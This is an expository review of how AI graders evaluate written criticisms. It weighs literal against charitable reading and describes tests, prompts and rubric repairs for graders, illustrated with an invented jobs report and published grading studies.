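Criticisms that seem right by accident also caused disputes. In one case, a critic made a correct point and then gave an example so wrong that the criticism would have been clearer without it. The raters disagreed about how much credit the correct point deserved. Under the rubric, a bad example can lower the strength score only if it shows that the critic meant something else. To apply that rule, a grader has to read the whole criticism literally, because a grader that stopped at the first sentence would credit a point the critic may not have understood.

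Three disagreements remained large after the discussion. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about an intuition concerning freedom. The target text argues that only other people's actions can make someone unfree, so poverty cannot. The critic compares a person born without legs to one whose government removes their legs at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. One rater gave this criticism an overall score of 0.35 and three gave it 0.70 to 0.78. They all found it clear but disagreed about whether it was convincing.

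The last one was about pricing in. The target text proposes that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critic objects that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Four raters gave overall scores of 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. Read literally, the target text doesn't mention that right, so the critic has added something. But anyone who proposes to relocate people by force presumably knows that they might object. Under the pricing-in rule, raters have to consider what an author must have known as well as what the text says, which here conflicts with the instruction to read literally.

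Akarajaradwong and colleagues traced the disagreement over the Thai bar answers to the rubric, not the raters, who agreed on what the candidate had left out. A more precise regulation could settle that dispute, but no rubric can specify in advance what every ambiguous sentence means.

### The principle of charity

Philosophers call the opposite policy the principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to prefer the reading that makes a speaker right or reasonable. Neil Wilson introduced it in 1959 as the rule that we should take a name to refer to whatever would make "the largest possible number of statements true". W. V. O. Quine extended it to translation the following year, arguing that a speaker's silliness, "beyond a certain point, is less likely than bad translation". Donald Davidson went further in the 1970s and held that charity is not optional, because to understand other people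 at all "we must count them right in most matters".

Davidson gives the example of a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the second one stands. If the friend has good eyesight and a clear view, they probably use the word "yawl" differently rather than having misjudged the mast's position. A grader could treat the critic who wrote "cost-benefit analysis" the same way. The critic more likely used the term loosely than imagined a section the report doesn't have.

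Being charitable about what a word means does not by itself justify being charitable about how good an argument is. In *A New Approach to Charity*, Trudy Govier distinguishes three versions of the principle of charity for arguments. Truistic charity is just careful reading, with attention to context and irony. Moderate charity means choosing the reading that gives the most plausible argument when the wording, context and other evidence support several readings equally well. Strong charity means finding the most reasonable argument an interpreter could draw from the passage, even against the evidence of the words. Govier accepts moderate charity but rejects strong charity because it "licenses too much alteration of the data".

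Two of her examples show the difference. The head of a Canadian nuclear company said that underground vaults could store radioactive waste safely. "Safely" might mean with no risk at all or with a small, acceptable risk. Both are ordinary uses of the word, so moderate charity means choosing the second, which is more likely to be true. A newspaper columnist wrote during the Cold War that the nuclear weapons then in place "will not disappear". The columnist had introduced this as one of two things that were "certain", so adding "in the foreseeable future" would replace the claim with a better one that the columnist chose not to make.

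By the same test, a grader can take "there is no sensitivity analysis" to mean that nothing tests the main result, but it cannot take "the assumptions are questionable" to mean a specific argument about multipliers. If the grader invents that argument, its score measures how well the grader knows the subject.

In *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation*, Stevens calls this kind of invention egocentric charity, because the interpreter looks for whatever would be a good reason from their own point of view. She says that the arguer then doesn't find out that the original argument was weak, and everyone else hears the interpreter's reason instead of the arguer's. In the alternative, emic charity, the interpreter looks for what the arguer took to be a good reason.

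A grader often has only a sentence or two from an anonymous critic, and the wording is then usually the best guide to what the critic meant. Emic charity requires learning how the other person sees the world, and such a short criticism gives the grader little evidence of that. Stevens doubts that staying closer to the literal words would help, because even a small change can lead away from what the arguer meant. That is a serious objection to treating literalness as a goal in itself, but here the grader is using the wording as evidence of the critic's meaning.

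The reasons for charity are also weaker when a model wrote the criticism. Stevens discusses what people owe one another when they argue, and sets aside arguments that an AI offers. Govier bases moderate charity on the presumption that arguers are trying to give good reasons for what they believe, and says this presumption does not hold for television advertisements, whose makers want only to persuade. A model trained to earn a grader's approval is arguably closer to the advertiser.

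Lewiński points out in *The Paradox of Charity* that an analyst who reads one party to a dispute charitably may easily become uncharitable to the other. If a grader takes "creates 400 jobs" in the sense that suits the consultants, the critic who mentions displaced jobs seems to have misread them, but the sense that suits the critic makes the consultants seem mistaken. LMCA's rule for ambiguous texts deals with this by favouring the target text. Stevens reports that Lewiński recommends using charity only when nothing else can resolve the uncertainty. A grader following this advice would first check whether the rest of the report makes clear which kind of jobs the consultants counted.

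### Letter and spirit in grading guidelines

Criteria raise the same problem as criticisms. An AI safety researcher checking thirty of a model grader's verdicts by hand found one that seemed both correct and absurd. The grader's guidelines were to look for false claims about a particular subject, but the answer discussed a different one. The grader wrote that the answer had failed to address the question and contained no claims about the right subject to evaluate, then passed it.

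Whether this was a mistake depends on what the verdict was for. If the researcher wanted to know how often a model says false things about the subject, the pass was correct, and failing the answer would have mixed up two kinds of error. The pass was wrong if it was supposed to mean that the user got a good answer. The literal reading did have the clear benefit of exposing the gap in the guidelines, which a grader that quietly failed the answer would have hidden.

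The researcher expects that more detailed guidelines would only run into the same problem in finer detail, since nobody can list every case in advance. That is probably true in general, but this case is easy to fix with a separate verdict for answers with nothing to check, which would keep them out of both the passes and the failures.

The researcher also concluded that the measured failure rate is a lower bound on the true rate if the grader tends to follow the letter of its guidelines, and an upper bound if it tends to follow their spirit. The lower bound holds only if the criterion for failure is narrower than its purpose, so that every answer that meets the wording really is a failure.

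Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people ask a model about Newport in Wales:

- 65 answers are correct and mention no other town.
- 15 are correct and add that there is also a Newport in Rhode Island.
- 12 make a false claim about the Welsh town.
- 8 describe only the town in Rhode Island.

If the goal is to count the people who were not correctly informed about the Welsh town, there are 20 failures. A criterion that fails answers with "a false claim about Newport in Wales" catches 12 and misses the 8 about the wrong town. The literal count is a lower bound, as the researcher expected.

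Now suppose the purpose is to catch answers about the wrong town, and the criterion fails any answer that "mentions another Newport". Eight answers are about the wrong town, but a literal grader also fails the 15 correct answers that mention the Newport in Rhode Island in passing, so it reports 23 failures. The criterion is broader than its purpose, so the literal count is an upper bound on the number of real failures.

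A criterion can also be too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. With the second criterion, the grader would miss the 12 false answers and fail 15 good ones, so 27 of its 100 verdicts would be wrong. These errors nearly cancel out in the total, so the estimate of how many people were not correctly informed would be 23, close to the true figure of 20. Such a count can look accurate, but it is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

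The second half of the researcher's conclusion is no more reliable. A grader that understood the purpose perfectly would report the true number of failures, but one that departs from the wording can report too many or too few, and a generous one reports too few. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gives an example from a study of graders whose scores are used as training rewards. An essential rubric item required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The answer concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified, but GPT-4o-mini still gave it credit. Because the rubric items were explicit, the study attributes such disagreements to how strictly each grader applies them. When a criterion's wording matches exactly what its author wants, as it did here, the literal and substantive readings are the same, so a lenient grader departs from both.

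Literal reading can bias a grader of criticisms in either direction, depending on which verdict one counts. The NeurIPS checker's criterion for "refuted" is too broad for counting mistaken criticisms, because a paper can contain the item a reviewer asked for without answering the concern. Reading that criterion literally would make reviewers look wrong more often than they are, except where the checker uses its "partial" verdict. A criterion that accepted any criticism of something the paper lacks would make reviewers look right more often than they are, since a paper lacks many things that it doesn't need.

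## How can one test whether a grader responds to the concern or to the words?

The pairwise ranking error and similar measures show how often a grader disagrees with an expert, but not what the grader was reacting to. A researcher can test this by changing one thing about a criticism and checking whether the verdict changes. A rewording test changes the wording but keeps the underlying concern, so the verdict should stay the same. A changed-concern test uses a small edit to turn a real concern into a mistaken one, or the reverse, so the verdict should change.

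In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this pair of tests for graders of any kind of text. They argue that research on graders has mostly covered the rewording test, by checking whether verdicts depend on features such as length, order or formatting.

### Why one test is not enough

A grader that gives every criticism the same score passes the rewording test perfectly but misses every change of concern. One that reverses its verdict after any edit catches every change of concern but fails the rewording test. Chen and colleagues prove that a grader's success rate on one test does not limit its rate on the other, so even a perfect result on rewording doesn't show whether a grader would notice a different concern.

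Suppose, with invented figures, that two graders each judge 100 pairs of each kind and call every criticism either sound or unsound.

| Grader | Same verdict after rewording | New verdict after a change of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Grader X | 97 of 100 (97%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Grader Y | 88 of 100 (88%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| A grader that always says "sound" | 100 of 100 (100%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |

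For most purposes Y is the better grader, even though rewording sometimes changes its verdict, because it misses only 25 of the 100 changes to the underlying concern, while X misses 80. On the rewording test alone, X scores better than Y, and a grader that ignores its input scores best.

Pooling the results can hide this. With 900 rewordings and 100 changes of concern, the same rates would give X 893 correct responses out of 1,000, Y 867 and the constant grader 900. Test sets can easily become lopsided in this way. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that reformats, paraphrases, lengthens and shortens answers. For ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts, only one of the toolkit's tests rewrites an answer so that the verdict should change. The paper reports results for each test separately, but most tests used only ten samples,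 so a single verdict moves a score by ten percentage points.

Some of Y's 12 changed verdicts may also have nothing to do with wording. If Y gives the same verdict on only 94 of 100 criticisms when it grades identical text twice, rewording has lowered agreement by 6 points rather than 12. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) make this correction in *JudgeSense*, although they reword the instruction to the grader and leave the graded text alone. They don't interpret the corrected figure when a grader agrees with itself less than 90% of the time, because its agreement has little room to fall and it can look insensitive to wording. After the correction, rewording the instruction still reduced agreement on all four of their tasks, most of all when graders gave ratings from 1 to 5.

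A grader could get perfect rates on both tests and still be wrong about every criticism. If it called sound criticisms unsound and unsound ones sound, it would keep its verdict after every rewording and change it after every change of concern. So the researcher also has to know the right verdict for each criticism.

### A matched set from the jobs report

The consultants in the invented jobs report count direct jobs but not displaced ones. Four criticisms of their report cover every combination of wording (accurate or inaccurate) and underlying concern (real or absent).

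| Criticism | Wording accurate? | Concern holds? | Literal grader | Substantive grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The cost-benefit analysis ignores displaced jobs." | No | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| 2. "Where the report weighs costs against gains, it leaves out displaced jobs." | Yes | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3. "Where the report weighs costs against gains, it leaves out direct jobs." | No | No | Rejects | Rejects |
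| 4. "Where the report weighs costs against gains, it leaves out the term 'cost-benefit analysis'." | Yes | No | Accepts | Rejects |

Criticisms 1 and 2 form a rewording pair, and only the literal grader changes its verdict. Criticisms 2 and 3 form a changed-concern pair, but swapping "displaced" for "direct" also makes the sentence false, so a literal grader can pass any number of such pairs. Criticisms 2 and 4 separate the two graders because criticism 4 is literally true, but omitting the term doesn't make the job estimate worse. A grader therefore has to judge whether the omission is a problem. A good changed-concern test needs many pairs in which both sentences are accurate.

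A test for over-reading needs a pair of criticisms, one of them edited to remove the concern. If "The multiplier of 2.0 is questionable because published ones start at 1.1" becomes "The assumptions are questionable", the score should drop sharply. A grader that over-reads would supply the missing argument itself and leave the score high.

A researcher can also keep the criticism fixed and edit the target text. Suppose the criticism is "There is no sensitivity analysis", and the text has a section with that title but no test of its main figure. Renaming the section "Robustness checks" makes the wording look right but doesn't address the concern, so the verdict should stay the same. Adding a table of job totals for multipliers from 1.1 to 2.3 does address it, so the verdict should change. This method avoids arguments about whether two criticisms mean the same thing.

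Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited target texts in this way to test systems that write reviews. They made 540 harmless edits to 133 papers, such as switching to British spelling, and 391 edits that broke the reasoning, such as turning a correlation into a cause. None of the systems reacted significantly more to the broken reasoning, as measured by the number of comments on soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score. To check that these measures could detect a reaction, they built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the planted flaw, and its reaction showed clearly on all three. The models are now old, and writing a review is harder than grading a criticism that names the flaw. But the artificial reviewer is worth copying, because without one a null result might only mean that the measures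 were not sensitive enough.

### Do graders notice a change of meaning?

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* includes a test that rewords criticisms, but the studies that combine edits that keep the meaning with edits that change it use other texts. Chen and colleagues asked seven models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the format, register or word order. Others made the claim broader or more confident, for instance by turning "some" into "all" or deleting "may".

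Requiring a larger score difference before a verdict counts as changed can make a grader look steadier. Chen and colleagues therefore chose a cut-off for each model at which it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the surface edits. With these cut-offs, the seven models kept their verdicts after an average of 94.5% of surface edits, but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that altered meaning. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of those edits. All seven are small or inexpensive, so the strongest graders may do much better.

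The models detected a strengthened quantifier 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge only 21.0% of the time. If graders of criticisms have the same weakness, they will do poorly on cases like LMCA's example about AI memory, which depended on the word "potentially".

Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, tested whether models recognise when two statements express the same idea. The statements were hypotheses about unexpected experimental findings in biology, each with a chain of causes from a first molecular event to the finding. One set of edits reworded a hypothesis or used other names for the same biological entities. Another replaced either the first step in the chain or one in the middle.

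The researchers compared a count of shared words, a similarity score based on embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and a grader, Claude Opus 4.6. All three classified every reworded pair as the same idea. When the first step changed, the grader classified 83% of pairs as different, the embedding score 8% and the word count none. The word count therefore scored the same as the constant grader in the worked example, perfect on rewording and zero on changed meaning.

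The grader's result depended heavily on its rubric. Without one, it called only 38% of the first-step pairs different. A version of the rubric with separate questions about the first event, the route and the outcome raised this to 96%. Replacing a middle step rarely changed the verdict under either rubric (13% and 21%), but it is less clear that the verdict should have changed. Under the rubric, a different route counts as a different idea only if the difference is "load-bearing", and no expert had decided which middle steps were load-bearing.

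Byun and colleagues' validation mostly shows that the grader is consistent. On 180 pairs of generated hypotheses, repeating the question changed no verdicts and swapping the order changed five. Three models agreed with one another on 96–98% of pairs. Software also confirmed that each edit had changed only the intended step. None of this shows that a biologist would agree with the grader about when two ideas are different, and the researchers leave expert validation to future work.

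### Can the rubric alone predict the verdict?

Another way to look for surface cues is to hide the text being graded. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, mark answers to health questions as passing or failing criteria written by clinicians. They then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the criterion alone.

Always guessing the more common verdict would have been right for 78–89% of criteria on the main dataset, so raw accuracy means little. Balanced accuracy weights passes and fails equally, so that strategy would score 50%. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 80–88%, depending on which model had written the answers. Rubrics for research questions also predicted verdicts better than chance.

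This doesn't show that the grader ignored the answers, because a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable too. Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so an answer is more likely to fail "gives the correct starting dose" than "suggests seeing a doctor".

Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments to address this problem. In one, a model wrote one answer that met a criterion and one that violated it. The grader passed the good answer and failed the bad one in 37.7% of 493 pairs. It did the reverse in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each answer would produce the right pattern 25% of the time, so the grader was responding to the answers, but weakly.

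The other experiment kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's. Nearly all the remaining answers failed both versions of the criterion. This isn't always a mistake, because an answer that never mentions a dose fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose".

The researchers inspected the edited answers and criteria by hand, but they accept that ambiguous criteria or badly constructed answers may explain some of the failures. They also say they have not established what causes the link between rubric and verdict. The grader and the model that wrote the edits were small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current graders.

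A classifier that sees only the criticisms would be a useful check on a test set. If it can predict the experts' labels, a grader could do well without reading the target text. Chen and colleagues found that programs using only surface features could pick the preferred answer 55–67% of the time in four public benchmarks, where chance is 50%.

### What people need to label

If a model decides whether an edit changed the concern, the test may only measure whether that model and the grader make the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues gave each pair of sentences to three people who didn't know which one had been edited. These reviewers confirmed the intended effect for 246 of 288 edits meant to change the meaning, but for only 96 of 190 surface edits, which were meant to preserve it. Padding was a particular problem because phrases such as "as is well known" look like filler but claim something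 that the evidence doesn't show. A rewording test with many such edits would penalise graders for responding to a real difference.

Whether an edit should change a grader's score also depends on what the grader is scoring. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) point out in *SANE* that a formatting change shouldn't affect a score for faithfulness to a source but may affect one for professionalism. They check separately that a planned edit suits the criterion, that the edited text carries out the plan, and that the expected effect applies in that case. Likewise, correcting a criticism's wrong label should affect its correctness score in LMCA but not its strength score.

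Annotators should therefore judge separately whether each criticism's wording is accurate and whether its underlying concern holds. A single "correct" label would force them to choose between the two for the displaced-jobs criticism. The order of the questions also matters. Kim and colleagues asked their scientists about significance only if a criticism was correct, and about evidence only if it was also at least marginally significant. That saves time, but if a form stopped at inaccurate wording, annotators could not record that the concern was real. To detect over-reading, annotators also need to say whether the critic expressed the concern at all.

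The material annotators read can affect their labels as much as the question they are asked. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had two models label 800 claims from peer reviews, once from the paper alone and once from the discussion with the authors, while a person settled disagreements. The two sets of labels matched for 175 claims, or 22%, barely more than the 20% or so expected by chance. Human annotators agreed with the discussion-based labels on 90.3% of a 300-claim sample, so misread discussions don't explain the mismatch. But the paper alone was often not enough to settle a claim, and authors may concede a weak criticism to please a reviewer or dispute a sound one. Neither set of labels can therefore replace asking an expert whether the concern holds.

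When a criticism makes several demands, each needs its own label. Byun and colleagues used a grader that labels demands separately to study exchanges in which one model proposed hypotheses and another criticised them. The grader split the criticisms into 332 demands and labelled 61% as conceded, 27% as answered, 9% as partly met and 3% as dropped. The researchers report no comparison of these labels with human ones. They also instructed the grader to ignore who is scientifically right, so "answered" means only that the reply addressed the demand and gave a reason, even a poor one.

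Rebuttal Bench, a test described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), comes closer to measuring whether a model can tell if a concern remains. The model reads reviewers' comments and the authors' reply, then marks each concern as resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. In several cases the authors ran a weaker experiment than the reviewer had requested, so a reply can sound responsive without fixing the problem. In some excerpts the reviewer later says they are satisfied, but the instructions tell the model not to treat this as proof that the concern was resolved.

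## Can a prompt make a grader address the substance?

When a grader rejects sound criticisms because of their wording, the easiest thing to change is its prompt. Instructions can change verdicts. In Katz and Zamir's experiments, prompting models to consider sympathy for the parties made their legal decisions a little less rigid. But a new prompt can also make a grader more lenient toward every criticism, which looks like an improvement if the grader used to be too harsh.

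### A strict and a generous mathematics grader

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, compared two grading prompts on an undergraduate discrete mathematics exam. Six models marked seven open-ended questions for about 28 students, and the researchers compared these marks with human graders' marks. The strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, while the generous prompt gave credit for valid mathematical ideas even when the notation, wording or presentation was imperfect. The difference between the prompts is close to that between literal and substantive reading, although the models graded exam answers rather than criticisms.

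Each cell below gives the strict result first and then the generous one. The error is the average gap between the model's mark and the human mark, in points.

| Model | Error per question | Correlation per question | Correlation of total marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.48, 1.88 | 0.43, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.50, 2.01 | 0.14, 0.19 | 0.01, 0.20 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2.22, 1.89 | 0.55, 0.56 | 0.38, 0.41 |
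| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29, 1.87 | 0.49, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52, 2.02 | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.49, 2.11 | 0.51, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.44 |

The error fell for all six models, by about a fifth on average. It was still large relative to the human marks, which spanned only about 4 to 10 points for a single question. The average correlation per question barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.45.

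We would expect roughly this result if the generous prompt mainly raised everyone's marks. Suppose a strict grader marks every answer 3 points too low. A prompt that makes it add 2 points each time cuts the error from 3 to 1, but the correlation stays the same, and the grader is no better at telling a good answer from a bad one.

Sapkota and Murshed added the generous prompt after preliminary grading showed that the strict one was sometimes too harsh. Any prompt that raised the marks somewhat would probably have reduced the error.

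The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to interpret. The generous prompt may have made it worse at ranking students, since its correlation with the human totals fell from 0.58 (95% interval about 0.26 to 0.78) to 0.34 (about −0.04 to 0.63). But with only 28 students, the fall could be chance. The model's correlation with the human marks rose from 0.24 to 0.77 on the first question and from 0.52 to 0.82 on the fifth, but fell from 0.42 to 0.08 on the last, so the prompt may also have helped it recognise valid ideas on some questions. Sapkota and Murshed don't report repeat runs, so we can't tell how much the correlations would have varied with the same prompt.

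A simple control would show whether the generous prompt makes the grader more discerning or only raises its marks. The researchers could use some of the human-marked scripts to work out how far each prompt's marks are too low on average, correct for that, and compare the remaining errors on the other scripts. If the generous prompt still had the smaller error, a general rise in marks couldn't be the reason. They could also include pairs of answers that the strict grader scores equally, one with a valid idea in clumsy notation and one with a neatly written mistake. A prompt that improves discernment should raise the first answer's mark without changing the second's.

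### Rules about wording

A prompt can also give the grader specific rules of interpretation. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, had 15 open models mark 631 German answers to questions in economics and medicine. Under one set of instructions, the grader may accept synonyms, must not infer anything the student did not state, and must choose the lower score when in doubt.

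These rules would deal with two of the invented criticisms of the jobs report. The synonym rule would let the grader take "cost-benefit analysis" to mean the part where the consultants weigh costs against gains, so it would not dismiss the criticism about displaced jobs. The ban on inference would stop the grader from reading an argument about multipliers into "The assumptions are questionable."

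"There is no sensitivity analysis" is a harder case because the critic never says that the analysis should cover the job count, so a grader could treat that as unstated content. In a doubtful case, the last rule would push the grader towards rejection. The ban on inference therefore needs an exception for what a term ordinarily implies. For example, "sensitivity analysis" ordinarily implies that the analysis covers the main result.

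In Baumartz and colleagues' study, replacing one human rater with a model kept or improved the raters' agreement on 91 of 103 criteria. That figure is based on the best of about 50 or more combinations of model and prompt for each criterion, so it isn't evidence for these three rules in particular.

*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reprints another rule from the grading template for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations. Normally, the grader marks a criterion as met only if the answer satisfies every part of it. But if the criterion contains "such as", "for example" or "including", the answer doesn't have to mention all the examples that follow. The template illustrates this with a criterion about stomach and bowel side effects of iron supplements "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation". An answer that mentions only cramps still meets it.

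The rule describes how people normally use such lists. A literal grader might look for nausea, vomiting and constipation and fail the answer about cramps, even though that answer makes the point the criterion's author wanted. Other researchers have reused the wording. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) translates the template line by line into Japanese, and *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes it in the grader prompt for a system that also uses rubric scores as training rewards.

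But the rule works by recognising phrases, and "including" is a risky one. If a criterion reads "lists the warning signs of a heart attack, including chest pain", its author probably considers chest pain essential, yet under the rule an answer could leave it out and pass. It is safer to make "must mention chest pain" a separate item, so that the grader doesn't have to guess.

The same template also requires a literal reading in one respect. Some criteria describe faults, such as "Is overly verbose", and carry negative points. The grader has to decide whether the answer has the fault, not whether the answer is good. A concise answer therefore gets "false" and avoids the penalty. Without this instruction, a model might mark the criterion "true" because the answer is good overall, and the answer would lose points.

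General encouragement seems to help a grader less than specific rules might. *ProfBench* (2025), a benchmark that requires professional knowledge, uses a very short grader prompt containing the answer, the criterion and an instruction to reply only "Yes" or "No". It also tested telling the model that it was an expert grader, asking it to analyse the whole answer from every angle, and having it write out its reasoning. These additions didn't improve the results, and they made the prompts cost much more to run. Replacing "Yes or No" with "1 or 0" had a larger effect, making the results 4.5% worse. None of the additions told the grader how to treat a list after "such as", so the result isn't evidence against specific rules of that kind.

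### Repairing the rubric

Sometimes the grader reads the criterion correctly, but the criterion itself is wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine defects in rubrics, including "Rigid", where a criterion is stricter or narrower than the task requires. For example, if the task is to write Python code that reads a table from a file, a rubric shouldn't require one particular library when others would do. The label doesn't apply if the task itself imposes the restriction, as when a user asks for exact field names.

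A rubric for criticisms of the jobs report might contain the criterion "says that the report lacks a sensitivity analysis of the multiplier". The criticism "The consultants should give a range for the job total, because multipliers vary" would fail, even though it raises the same concern. A better criterion would be "points out that the job total depends heavily on an untested multiplier". It accepts both criticisms without an instruction to be lenient, and it still excludes "The assumptions are questionable."

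To test whether such defects can be detected, Aich and colleagues introduced them into 60 rubrics written by experts. A simulated panel of five experts, all GPT-5.5, voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. The researchers turned the votes into a score from −1 (nobody considers it essential) to 1 (everybody does). Making half the criteria rigid lowered the average score by 0.87 for tasks that produce documents and other professional work, and by 0.42 for technical command-line tasks. Asking whether each criterion is essential therefore looks like a practical way to find excessive strictness.

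Asking a model directly what was wrong with a rubric worked less well. Claude Opus 4.8 named the right defect, or correctly found none, in 56.7% of cases, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A classifier using 17 measurements, including the panel's votes, identified the defect with 75.0% accuracy. But it compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which someone checking a new rubric wouldn't have. It also often confused rigid criteria with those that test the wrong thing. The experiment measured only detection, not how much repairing a rubric improves a grader's verdicts.

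Broadening one criterion isn't enough when two good answers take different routes. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, reviews the grading of legal answers, with German examination law as the main example. That law forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution wrong merely because it differs from the model answer. Nagl proposes giving each foreseeable alternative its own route through the rubric and sending unforeseen ones to the examiner.

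In Nagl's worked example, the answer to question A determines whether the candidate needs to discuss step B. There are three cases to keep apart:

- If the candidate defensibly answers no to A, step B doesn't arise. Its absence should not cost points, unless the task asks for it anyway.
- If the candidate wrongly answers no, the grader judges what follows in light of that decision, so that it doesn't punish the same mistake twice.
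- If the candidate reaches B and makes a new mistake there, that mistake counts separately.

The grader still needs a rule for setting the total. Suppose A is worth four points and B six. If a candidate properly stops at A, marking them out of ten would penalise a correct solution, but marking them out of four would give full marks for much less work. Nagl leaves this choice to the examiner. A grader also mustn't pick the highest-scoring route through an answer that contradicts itself, because that would be a form of over-reading.

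Critics can also give different reasons for thinking that the figure of 400 jobs is too high. One might argue that the programme draws workers away from other firms, while another might point to comparable programmes that created far fewer jobs per direct job. A checklist that required both arguments would mark each critic down for omitting one they didn't need.

Some evidence suggests that separate routes would help. Nagl reports that a grader given one reference solution per case for German legal cases disagreed with people most about presentation and about results reached by other lines of reasoning. But according to Nagl, no one has yet tested giving an automatic legal grader defensible alternative solutions. Adding material to the prompt also doesn't always help. In another study in the review, adding the official grading scheme and a sample solution raised GPT-5's agreement with human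 graders but lowered GPT-5.1's.

### Tying each mark to a passage

Sapkota and Murshed warn that a generous prompt can lead a grader to credit reasoning that isn't in the answer. They recommend giving credit only when the model can point to the part of the answer that earns it. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a grading protocol called RULERS around that idea and tested it with the recalibration control that the mathematics study lacks.

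The protocol has three stages. First, a model turns the rubric into a checklist of 20 items, which stays the same for every text. Second, the grader marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supports its judgements with word-for-word quotations from numbered sentences. Software checks that the quotations are real. For qualities that one sentence can't prove, such as tone, the grader can quote several representative passages, and it can lower its confidence when the evidence is weak. Third, a statistical model trained on 200 human-scored examples converts the results to the human scale.

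Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model. The plain prompt gives the model the rubric and asks for one score.

| Texts | Plain prompt | Plain prompt, recalibrated | Full protocol | Protocol without quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
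| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Recalibration alone accounts for about a third of the protocol's advantage on the two sets of essays, and for about half or more on the other two sets. Comparing only the first and third columns of results therefore overstates the protocol's effect. The remaining gain on the essays is large compared with the margins of error. On the summaries it is about one standard error, so it could be chance.

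Even on the essays, some of the gain may come from better weighting of the scores and other signals rather than from better reading. With the plain prompt, the statistical model had only one score per text. With the protocol, it had separate scores for several qualities as well as other signals, and could learn from human scores how much each one should count.

Removing the quotations lowered agreement on all four sets of texts, but only by 0.02 to 0.05, and the uncertainty is of similar size. The quotations are also useful because a person can check them. Nagl separates three questions: whether the passage exists, whether it means what the grader takes it to mean, and whether it justifies the points. Software can answer only the first. For example, a law student may state a rule in order to reject it, and a grader could quote that sentence as if the student had endorsed the rule.

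The same limits apply to the quotations that the NeurIPS checker uses to refute criticisms. Nagl suggests asking for a reason instead of a quotation when the fault is an omission, since an omission leaves nothing to quote. If a quotation is false, Nagl would treat that as a fault in the grading system and repeat the run or call in the examiner. The candidate would never lose points for it. Likewise, a grader of criticisms should not reject a criticism because the grader misquoted the report.

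### A prompt sequence for the jobs report

A sequence of short prompts can combine the ideas in these studies, handling a criticism's underlying concern and its wording separately. The text of the prompts here is invented.

1. Restate the concern. The model sees the critic's comments but not the report. "State in one sentence the problem this critic points to. Read technical terms as an ordinary reader in the field would. Do not add reasons or examples. If the critic points to no particular problem, answer 'none'."
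2. Check the concern against the text. In a new conversation, the model sees the report and the restated concern, but not the critic's own words. "Does this problem exist in the report, and does it make a conclusion less reliable? Quote the passage that comes closest to dealing with it, and explain whether it does. If you find none, list what you searched for."
3. Judge the wording. The model sees the report and the original criticism. "Is each statement true as written? List any that are not, however minor."
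4. Report both verdicts. The grader gives the results of steps 2 and 3 side by side and doesn't merge them into one score.

Hiding the report in the first step should prevent over-reading, because the model can't attribute to the critic a flaw it found on its own. Hiding the critic's words in the second step should prevent the model from rejecting a real concern because of the label the critic gave it. If the critic refers to "this assumption" or to a particular table, the first prompt will also need the relevant extract from the report.

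For four of the invented criticisms, the sequence ought to give these results:

| Criticism | Restated concern | Concern | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The cost-benefit analysis ignores displaced jobs." | The report counts new jobs without subtracting jobs lost elsewhere. | Holds | Wrong label |
| "There is no sensitivity analysis." | The report does not test how far its main result depends on its assumptions. | Holds | False, since a section has that title |
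| "The assumptions are questionable." | None | Nothing to check | Too vague to check |
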